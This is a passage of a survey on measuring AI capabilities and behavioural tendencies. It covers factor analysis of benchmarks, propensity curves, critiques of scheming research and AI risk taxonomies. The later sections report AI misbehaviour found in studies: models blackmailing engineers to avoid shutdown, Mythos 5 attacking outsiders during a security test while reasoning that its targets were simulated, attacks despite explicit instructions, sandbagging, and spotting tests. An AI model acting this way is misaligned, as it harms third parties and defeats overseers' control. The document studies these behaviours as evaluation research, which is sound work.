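Kearns also tested his model's predictions. He left out each task in turn, fitted the model to the other 18, and forecast the strongest fifth of scores on the missing task from the rest. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for size alone. His model's advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Its much larger advantage over size alone suggests that the factors don't merely measure size.

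### Six structures compared

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures, using answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks:

| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | All benchmarks measure the same ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
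| Hierarchy | Each benchmark's ability depends partly on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | The benchmarks' abilities are distinct but related | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability, plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the specific abilities may be related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Misfit (RMSEA) reflects how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the real ones, so lower is better. Prediction is scored on data held out from the fit, using the ranking measure from the ADeLe forecasts, where 0.5 is guessing. The most flexible structure has the lowest misfit but predicts badly, which suggests that it fits noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which does well on both. But independent factors predict just as well, so the evidence for a general factor here comes from the correlations between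 benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a label such as "mathematics" or "instruction following" marks a real category. Even the best structures left groups of questions, sometimes from different benchmarks, whose answers were more alike than the structures could explain.

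The benchmark accounted for 43% of the differences in scores, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The submitter's identity accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture and the way it had been adapted for use combined. It presumably stands in for things the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data. Adjusting for these influences changed the ranking most at the top. Only one model in the leaderboard's top 1%, which would be about 40 models, stayed in the top 1% on the general factor, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

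The general factor rose reliably with model size, as did the part of the score specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The part specific to instruction following hardly changed with size but was much higher in models set up for chat. Instruction following therefore looks like a separate skill that developers can add, though the data come from existing models rather than an experiment.

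### One factor from three unrelated skills

Benchmark scores can correlate even when the skills they measure have nothing in common and training a model in one never helps with the others. For example, each developer might put some overall level of effort into a model and divide it equally among coding, translation and image recognition. Suppose a model's score on each skill is this shared effort, which has a variance of 3 across models, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 4, and each pair of scores has a covariance of 3, so every pair has a correlation of 0.75.

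This is the same table of correlations as in the example at the start of this section. Factor analysis finds one factor that explains 75% of the variance, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found in real scores. The three scores do have one common cause, so the analysis isn't wrong, but that cause is the developer's effort, and the models have three separate skills.

Overlap between tests can have a similar effect. Burnell and colleagues (2023) mention that human abilities may correlate because complex tasks use several of them. Suppose one test needs reading and arithmetic, a second needs reading and logic, and a third needs arithmetic and logic. If the three abilities are unrelated and count equally, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, although no ability is common to all three tests.

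Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep one, because training them to predict ordinary web text improved their performance on tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

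Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. The instruction-following result in *AI Cartography* also supports the contingent world. Both findings are incompatible with the strictest form of the deep world, in which developers can't choose a model's profile at all. A weaker form, in which models have one large shared ability and a few additional skills, could still be right.

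Epoch suggests finding an unusual test that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it still correlate with the general dimension. If shared effort is the whole explanation for that dimension, the scores shouldn't correlate with it, because nobody has put effort into that skill. Epoch admits that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training and so can't tell which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which creates a selection effect. The visual puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used are the sort of test Epoch has in mind, but many more models would have to take them.

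An experiment could better distinguish the two explanations. A developer could take several copies of one model, give some of them extra training in coding only, and test all of them on new questions in coding, translation and image recognition. In the contingent world, only coding would improve. In the deep world, where all three tests have the same loading, a gain of one standard deviation in coding should come with a similar gain in the other two. Extra training on every kind of data wouldn't distinguish the explanations, since all the scores would rise in both worlds.

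The real result would probably fall between the two, with coding practice helping a lot with logic puzzles and hardly at all with recognising birds. If researchers repeated the experiment for each skill, they would have a table showing how much training in each one improves the others. That table would be a much better basis for categories than a table of correlations.

### Factors that change when the models change

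Zhou and colleagues, who built ADeLe, object that such factors depend on which models and tests are in the table. In the example of the three skills, suppose an analyst keeps only models from developers who made similar efforts, which reduces the variance of effort from 3 to 0.5. The correlations then fall from 0.75 to 0.33, although neither the skills nor the remaining models have changed.

Real data behave in much the same way. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that this figure depends on the range of models each benchmark covers. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way. Benchmarks that cover only recent models are more likely to rank them differently.

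The results also depend on which tests are included. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found that two components explained 90% of the variance in scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, but that eight were needed for a collection of 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. The five included HumanEval, a programming test, but not MMLU-Pro, which had a correlation of just 0.04 with HumanEval. Including MMLU-Pro would presumably have made the general factor look weaker.

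The same dependence hides some abilities altogether. As with tests of human adults, an ability that every model has can't appear as a factor, and neither can one that no model has yet. This method would therefore miss a new ability, possibly a dangerous one, until some models had it and others didn't, whereas a fixed scale could already include a level for it.

This objection is very strong against anyone who reads a factor score as a fact about one system. It's weaker against using factors to test whether two categories are distinct, because two abilities can only vary separately across a set of systems. The analyst has to justify the choice of that set. A leaderboard full of slightly altered copies of a few popular models is a poor choice. Ilić and Gignac took steps to deal with this, as did Hardy and colleagues.

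One reply to the objection is to anchor the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the zero and the unit. But it fits all the data together, so other models' values can still shift slightly when new results arrive. A stricter method would freeze the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model that scores 73% on it has a capability of 2.5, regardless of how other models score. That would make the index more like ADeLe's scales. But the frozen values become outdated if the benchmark's questions leak into training data, and new models will then look more capable than they are.

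Another response is to model size and provenance directly, as Kearns and *AI Cartography* do. This removes some of the influence that the choice of models has on the result, but it can only correct for factors that someone has recorded, and leading companies often keep their models' size and training data secret. Both studies relied on public leaderboards of open models, so their results may not apply to the systems people use most.

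The best reply is that factors can predict the scores of new models. A factor that came only from the peculiarities of one table should fail on models outside it, and the formulas that Ruan and colleagues published in advance did not fail. But they checked the formulas only four months later, when developers were still building models in much the same way. If scores correlate because developers work on many skills at once, a factor will keep predicting well as long as they divide their effort in the same proportions. A harder test would be to forecast the scores of a model whose developer had deliberately neglected one skill. A forecast based on a single general factor should be too high for that skill if the contingent explanation is right, and roughly accurate if the deep one is.

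## Defining and measuring behavioural tendencies

Sycophancy, deception and scheming are harder to classify than arithmetic or memory. A capability test only has to find out what a model can do. A test for one of these tendencies has to find out whether the model will do it when it has the chance, as AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* points out. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government.)

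Terms for behavioural tendencies, such as "deception", are hard to apply because they imply motives. A sum can be marked wrong without knowing what caused the error, but a chatbot that gives a customer a wrong delivery date may be deceiving the customer or may just be mistaken, and the message is the same either way. Tests for the same tendency also differ, which partly explains how SycEval and ELEPHANT can rank Gemini at opposite ends for sycophancy. A tendency may also appear only in some settings. A model that is honest about delivery dates might still hide a bad trade from its manager.

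Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list several faults in existing tests. Most report a single rate, such as the share of biased answers, which depends on the mix of situations in the test. Many ask a model what it would do instead of giving it a task. Many also fail to separate tendency from ability, so a model that never manipulates anyone may just be bad at manipulation.

### A curve that falls on both sides

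In the usual item response curve, the chance of success never falls as ability rises, so the curve can't describe a tendency that a system can have too much of. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a hill-shaped curve instead. Each question has an "ideal band", a range of propensity levels at which a system is likely to succeed.

Suppose a system that likes red things must choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing more. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If it holds $200, only a strong preference does, so the second question has a wider band. The formula is

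P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and r is half its width. The first factor is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. The slope a′ is a + exp(1/r) − 1, which makes the sides steeper for narrow bands.

For a band from −2 to 4 with a = 1, r is 3 and a′ is about 1.40. The divisor is σ(4.19)², or 0.970.

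| Propensity θ | First factor | Second factor | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (midpoint) | 0.985 | 0.985 | 1 |
| −2 (lower limit) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.52 |
| −4 | 0.058 | 1.000 | 0.06 |

The curve is symmetric, so the chance is also 0.52 at 4 and 0.06 at 6. Without the divisor and the steeper slope, the chance of success would come out too low for narrow bands. For a band from 0 to 1, it would be only 39% even for a system exactly in the middle, though a system with no preference for red should find the $101 easily.

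If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary curve for capabilities. A capability is therefore a special case of a propensity, one that can never be excessive.

Each question needs two limits because a single ideal point would not distinguish a question where colour makes no difference, and any preference is acceptable, from one that requires almost perfect neutrality. The acceptable range has its midpoint at 0 in both cases, but it is infinitely wide in the first and very narrow in the second.

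### Four tendencies in twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They wrote roughly 350 multiple-choice questions for each, and kept them easy so that wrong answers would reflect the propensity rather than a lack of skill.

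GPT-4.1 set the band for each question, using a rubric with levels from −3 to +3. One question offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515, which is worth about $387 on average. GPT-4.1 gave this question a band from −1 to +3. The most cautious system and a mildly reckless one would both take the $500, but a strongly risk-seeking one would gamble.

GPT-4.1 had to start at 0 and work outwards, checking at each level whether a system would still usually choose the unbiased option, so every band includes 0. The formula would allow a band from 1 to 3, which would suit someone who thinks a medical assistant should be more cautious than an expected-value maximiser, but this procedure can't produce one. The procedure measures departure from neutrality as the rubric defines it.

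Ten of the twelve models were open models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model answered the questions without special instructions and then under seven system prompts, which ranged from an absolute preference in one direction to an absolute preference in the other. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured level was at least 0.9. For extraversion, only four of the twelve models reached 0.9.

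Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's correlation of 0.60 on extraversion as resistance to the instructions, but their detailed results suggest a failed fit. At six of the seven settings, GPT-4o's measured level rose steadily as instructed, from −1.94 to 2.30. The exception was the most introverted setting, where the estimate was +1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, too large for the estimate to be informative. The failure may be a side effect of the two-sided curve, because the fit uses only right and wrong answers, and a system that gets nearly everything wrong could be beyond either end of the band.

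The researchers also checked whether the bands help predict results on other questions. They used 360 questions about short texts. Half couldn't be answered from the text, so a good system should sometimes decline. They set nine models to three levels of ultracrepidarianism and trained forecasters on ADeLe's 18 demand ratings, with and without the bands. Adding the ultracrepidarianism band raised the average ranking score, where 0.5 is chance, from about 0.68 to 0.69.

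Next they used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities, including law-school and university admission tests, and a partly different set of twelve models. When the forecaster had trained on other questions from the same six benchmarks, the bands added 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. When it forecast a benchmark left out of its training, the bands added 0.019, and forecasts improved for ten of the twelve models (p = 0.007).

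These gains are small, although forecasts most need improvement on unfamiliar benchmarks. The forecaster used ratings of the questions, not each model's estimated propensity levels. The results therefore show that the bands contain useful information about questions, but are weaker evidence that a propensity level measured on one set of questions describes the model elsewhere.

The four propensities do not include sycophancy, deception or scheming, and most of the variation came from system prompts. A model that takes risks when prompted to may have a tendency to follow instructions rather than a tendency to take risks.

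### Scheming and the ape-language studies

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar complaint about research on AI scheming. Following earlier work, they define scheming as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Those attempts caused great excitement at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But the researchers were very attached to their animals, wrote down the most impressive moments, and never worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for success himself, recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's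 longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. After these findings, funding for the field collapsed.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, find four of the same faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and exaggerated language. People often retell the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind, but they seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a well-known experiment on sandbagging, researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers, and the models did. That result is consistent with models simply following instructions.

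Many of the experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes follows the alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent in the control, the original finding was about conflicting instructions and seemed alarming only because of the story.

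They object to mentalistic words, ones that attribute beliefs or desires, when the evidence doesn't establish the mental state the word implies. They say an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts, so a study that hasn't shown the agent has that picture hasn't shown deception. They also criticise the claim that models "know" when someone is evaluating them, because the evidence was that models could tell transcripts of evaluations from other transcripts. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

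"Scheming" is especially prone to the jingle fallacy, which is treating different things as the same because they share a name. The word can combine the claims that a system has goals people don't want, pursues them without instructions, hides them, or acts to influence its own training. Later papers may then cite a study that supports one of these claims as evidence for all four. Splitting the category would help because each claim needs a different experiment.

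One good reply to the critique is that a single transcript of a clear violation, with no control group, is enough to disprove a company's guarantee that its model never breaks its rules. It isn't enough to establish that the model has a trait, such as a tendency to break rules. Summerfield and colleagues make this point with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. We can't tell from one bad call whether the player cheats or made a mistake.

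Another reply is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is a risk but consider it a lesser one, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That assumes the people giving the orders mean well. An obedient model that can deceive people is still a serious risk if a fraudster is using it, but that risk belongs in a different category from the risk of a model deceiving its own user.

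A third objection is that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. This is a good argument for taking precautions early, but not for calling the evidence strong. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that their analogy between AI systems and chimpanzees fails in one respect, because only AI systems improve quickly. A study with every possible control might therefore appear after the system it tested is obsolete.

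### Failure categories drawn from transcripts

Researchers can avoid some of the argument over motives by classifying what happened in a transcript, the record of what a system wrote and did. The best-known example is MAST, Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. They built it from 150 transcripts with the help of expert annotators, who agreed with a kappa of 0.88, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. The accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven software frameworks.

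A kappa of 0.88 is very high, perhaps partly because many of the categories describe visible events, such as repeating a completed step or stopping before the task is done. But it measures agreement among experts who helped build the taxonomy, so other people might agree less.

Raters agree less on categories that require more interpretation. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), another study of agents working together, four experts judged "grounding", roughly whether the agents had stated and confirmed the facts they relied on. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was only about 0.40.

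Other researchers have since applied MAST to their own transcripts, which is a fair test of whether its categories fit new data. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives rates for 13 of the failure modes. The most common were repeating steps (15.7%), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task's specification (11.8%), while withholding information from another agent was rare (0.8%). *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to classify three failures from forecasting tasks. Two fitted easily, but no single category matched the third, in which the agents had drifted towards a compromise forecast.

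Papers have already begun to use the same group names with different meanings. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the first group, "system design issues", contains failures such as disobeying a role and losing track of the conversation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the same group as architectural flaws such as bad task routing and competition for resources. Anyone comparing rates of "system design issues" between papers should check which meaning each paper uses.

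Many failures also have more than one cause, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each case. This is more realistic, but the shares of different failures can add up to more than 100%, and raters have more chances to disagree.

A transcript category describes a single failure, so one transcript labelled "withheld information" isn't evidence that the model tends to withhold information.

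### Whether a trait holds across situations

A trait is useful for prediction only if behaviour in one situation gives some information about behaviour in others. As with capabilities, the best test is to train a model to change one behaviour and see what else changes.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic that used a test built from fictional ethical dilemmas, in which some earlier models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people on their own dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model itself faced no dilemma in those training cases.

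A bad score on the test might have been a reasonable sign of a broader problem before the model was trained on similar cases. After that training, a good score showed only that the model had learned to handle that kind of case. An evaluator who sees a perfect score therefore needs to know how the developer obtained it.

Which trait a model learns from examples of good behaviour also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then on the usual examples. Two models with identical training on examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents were used.

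A study at AISI found a gap between what models said about an action and whether they took it. Its first author, Olli Järviniemi, had co-written a paper on "spontaneous deception", one of those that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. The AISI study began with a real event in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack an unrelated software project during a cybersecurity test and wrote that the people involved were simulated.

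*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target. When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered, with about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When left to continue, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

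Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where they said attacking would do harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. But Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about harm, which would have missed the behaviour completely. Taxonomies need separate categories for judging an action correctly and acting on that judgement. Fang and colleagues found in their survey that researchers have mostly studied judging.

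Järviniemi and colleagues say that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". The term sounds like the language that Summerfield and colleagues warned against, but Järviniemi's team gives it a testable meaning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. Every one they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. If the invalid arguments had supported both conclusions, the label would have been wrong. Mythos 5 also used more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. It remains uncertain what the motive is, or whether "motive" is the right word, and the researchers describe their evidence about causes as indirect.

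They then tested eight models in 100 varied scenarios, again simulated. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If those statements reflect what stopped the models, which is hard to verify, Opus 5.5's score is a sign of restraint, while GPT-5.5's may only be a sign of limited ability. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might well score higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol did score higher, attempting an attack in 7% of runs.

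Recognising a test can also change the result. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models wrote this far more often, and they also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether those models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need scenarios that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work.

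## Combining published lists of AI risks

The AI Risk Repository, by Slattery and colleagues, combines 74 published lists of AI risks into one database and sorts the entries under shared headings. One event can fit several of its categories. Mythos 5's attempts to attack outsiders, for example, could count as a cyberattack, as a dangerous capability, or as an AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, and the repository has a separate category for each. The database gives a good picture of which risks people who write about AI have mentioned. It can't show which risks are likely or severe, though some of the uses Slattery and colleagues propose for it would need that information.

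### Finding and sorting the risks

In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, searched for documents that classify AI risks in general, leaving out lists confined to one industry or one kind of risk. The searches and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Software trained on the reviewers' choices ranked the documents by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped after screening 7,945, having found nothing relevant for a while. A software fault had pushed one of four papers they already knew to be important several thousand places down the queue. They found it by switching to a second model, which ranked it among the first two documents. They read 91 documents in full, kept 43, and published the 777 risks these contained in August 2024.

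The repository has since grown through recommendations, without a new search. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), it had more than 1,000 risks from 56 documents by December 2024. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The first 43 documents supplied about 18 risks each and the 31 added later supplied about 31 each, so the repository has grown partly because the newer lists are longer.

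The team recorded the risks as their authors presented them. To choose categories, they tried to classify a sample of the risks with an existing taxonomy, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated the process. Some lists classify risks by cause and others by effect, so the team built one taxonomy for each.

### The causal taxonomy

For causes, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy of the ways an AI system might become dangerous. The coders found his notion of "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that this blurred agents and tools, since people kill people with guns but guns aren't actors, and "actor" became "entity". The final version has three factors:

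| Factor | First option | Second option | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, 38% | AI, 42% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional, 35% | Unintentional, 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

If someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the entity is human, the intent is intentional and the timing is after deployment. "Other" covers both risks that involve both options and risks described without specifying either. A large "other" share may therefore mean that the causes are mixed or only that the descriptions are vague.

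The coders recorded whatever cause an author presented. Among entries about compromised privacy, they recorded AI as the responsible entity in 60% and humans in 26%. Some of that variation reflects different privacy problems, but two authors might also blame the same leak on different causes, such as the model that repeated someone's address or the people who left the address in the training data. In about half of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals, authors present the AI as acting intentionally. This shows how people write about AI and is not evidence that AI systems have intentions.

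### The domain taxonomy

For effects, the team began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It had six areas. Many entries about unreliable or misaligned systems didn't fit, so the team added a seventh:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
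| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

The domains overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, and the coders put each entry under the domain that seemed most relevant. For example, a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon fits both "weapon development" in the fourth domain and "dangerous capabilities" in the seventh, whose description includes harm caused by malicious people. The subdomains also mix harms, such as exposure to toxic content, with hazards, such as a lack of transparency, so nobody could rank all 24 by risk as they stand.

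### How well the categories hold up

The repository has almost no evidence on whether different people would code the same risk the same way. Before the main screening, two reviewers independently judged the same 23 randomly chosen documents and agreed on 21, or 91%. But only about one document in 190 reached the full-text stage, so two people who rejected every document would probably have agreed more often. The reviewers also agreed on every document in a 10% sample of the full texts. Both checks covered only which documents to include. A single reviewer coded each risk entry and discussed some of them with the team. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't tested whether outsiders can apply the categories reliably.

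This matters more now that other people use the categories. Incidents in the AI Incident Database are labelled with them automatically, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative maps laws to the same domains. Testing the categories would take little work. Five people who had no part in the project could each classify the same 200 entries, and their kappa for each subdomain would show which boundaries need work.

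The team classified 1,480 of the 1,725 entries by cause (86%) and 1,506 by domain (87%). Of the entries it couldn't classify by cause, 136 lacked the necessary detail and 87 didn't describe a risk. One was just "Governance - Regulation". The high success rates are weak evidence for the categories, because the team had adjusted the categories until the entries fitted.

New documents are a fairer test of the taxonomy. Since the first version, the repository has gained 31 documents and more than 900 entries, but only one subdomain, for risks from several AI systems interacting. The existing categories seem to have held up well, though broad categories can last because they take in entries that don't belong. One of the 31 documents, added in December 2024, is a framework by Coghlan and Parker on harm to nonhuman animals, including intentional harm. All of its entries that the coders could place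 by domain went under "environmental harm", which the taxonomy describes in terms of energy use, materials and carbon footprints. An AI system designed to help poachers would fit that description poorly.

### What the counts can show

Counting entries helps find gaps. The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20. Only two documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and only five mention multi-agent risks. A company that relied on one typical list would therefore miss most of the risks that other documents cover, although a list may be narrow on purpose.

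The counts are much less useful for judging how much attention a topic gets, because the answer depends on whether one counts entries or documents. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of entries and competition between AI developers makes up 1%, but 21% of documents mention competition and only 7% mention multi-agent risks. One of those few documents is entirely about multi-agent risks, and authors who specialise in a topic tend to divide it into many entries.

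Duplicates distort the counts too. Slattery and colleagues call the 1,725 risks "distinct", but the database includes three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and Slattery's team describes some of the risks in them as near-identical. Keeping the duplicates is reasonable, because merging two entries means deciding that they describe the same risk, and a wrong decision would create the jingle that the repository is meant to reduce. But entries repeated by one research group shouldn't be counted as independent opinions.

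Even perfect counts of mentions wouldn't measure risk. An entry for plagiarism counts as much as an entry for a pandemic, and authors may write often about a harm because it is common, because it is frightening, or because earlier authors wrote about it. Slattery and colleagues say they did not capture likelihood or severity, but they seem to overlook this in some of their advice. They suggest that regulators use training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions (38% elsewhere in their paper) and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI. These percentages are shares of descriptions, so they would be the same even if one of the human-caused risks did more damage than all the other risks put together.

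### The same method applied to mitigations

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, an overlapping team (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on proposals for reducing risk. They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and placed 815 of them in 23 subcategories. The other 16 included "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", which are hard to treat as specific actions.

All 13 documents discuss "risk management", but they disagree about what it includes. Some definitions cover only identifying, evaluating and reducing risks, while others add governance or monitoring after release. The new taxonomy doesn't resolve this, because its risk management subcategory, with 125 mitigations, overlaps with its separate subcategories for monitoring after deployment and for risk disclosure, as Saeri and colleagues admit. Two companies could therefore both report that they practise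 risk management when only one checks its systems after release.

### From a category to a score

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, object that almost all risk taxonomies "stop at the catalog". A list may name a risk without explaining how to test for it, what number the test should produce or how bad a given number is. Their own taxonomy, written for the auditing company Eticas, has 70 active subcategories, and they work through one of them, the leaking of personal information:

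1. They separate the risk from its mechanisms, the ways in which it can arise. In "disclosure", someone enters personal data into the model's context and the model later reveals it to another party. In "memorisation", the model repeats personal data from its training.
2. They choose probes, which are test procedures of increasing strength. For disclosure, the model sees no example of a model giving away such data, then one example, then three.
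3. They calculate a metric, here the share of trials in which the data appears in the output.
4. They convert each result into a severity from 0 to 5, using fixed thresholds.
5. They convert the highest severity into a grade from A to E, and add a label for whether the problem is isolated or widespread.

The grade for an early version of GPT-4 was based on published results on email addresses from the DecodingTrust benchmark. Disclosure rates of 0%, 51% and 84% gave severities of 1, 4 and 5, and therefore a grade of E, labelled "systemic".

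Neither the average of the three rates, 45%, nor the grade shows how quickly the model's protection fails. A model that disclosed 84% of the addresses under all three conditions would presumably get the same E and label, though it would be far more dangerous to ordinary users. Because the grade is based on the worst result, extra probes can lower it but never raise it. An auditor who tries ten attacks will tend to give worse grades than one who tries three, so grades are comparable only when the probes are the same.

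The highest severity begins at a rate of 60% for disclosure but at 30% for memorisation, because a person whose data was in the training set may not know that it is exposed. A rate of 45% would therefore get the highest severity for memorisation but a lower one for disclosure. Using different thresholds is a sensible judgement, but it isn't calibration in the metrologist's sense, because there is no independent standard of severity to compare the readings with. Galdon Clavell and colleagues nevertheless call the severities "calibrated". They describe the thresholds as a first attempt and keep the equivalent thresholds for other categories private, so outsiders can check only this example.

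The score covers email addresses but not medical records. It doesn't measure how often real users would supply the examples that weaken the model, or what happens to people whose addresses are leaked. A third mechanism, in which data passes from one customer to another, has no test yet, and Eticas's scheme makes that gap visible.

The objection is only partly fair to the repository. Slattery and colleagues set out to create a common reference and deliberately excluded documents about how to assess risks, so the lack of assessment methods isn't a defect. But they also claim that the repository "operationalizes vague regulatory concepts" by giving examples. Galdon Clavell and colleagues are right on this point, because an inspector can't learn from an example of a risk what to measure or what result would be acceptable.

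Some lists are easier to turn into tests than others. AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, lists 314 types of risk drawn from government rules in the United States, the European Union and China and from the policies of 16 AI developers. If a rule forbids an output, testers can ask a model for it and count how often the model produces it. But a list drawn from rules tends to miss harms that nobody has prohibited. Prompting a single model also can't measure harms such as unemployment, concentrated power and weak regulation, which belong to the repository's socioeconomic and environmental domain, which accounts for 19% of the entries.

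### Machine-readable ontologies

A machine-readable ontology states how risks, harms and the people affected are related, in a standard format that software can follow. For example, it can state that a leaked address is a kind of privacy harm and that the harm falls on the person who lives there. A program can easily open a spreadsheet of risks, but it can't infer these relations from the labels alone.

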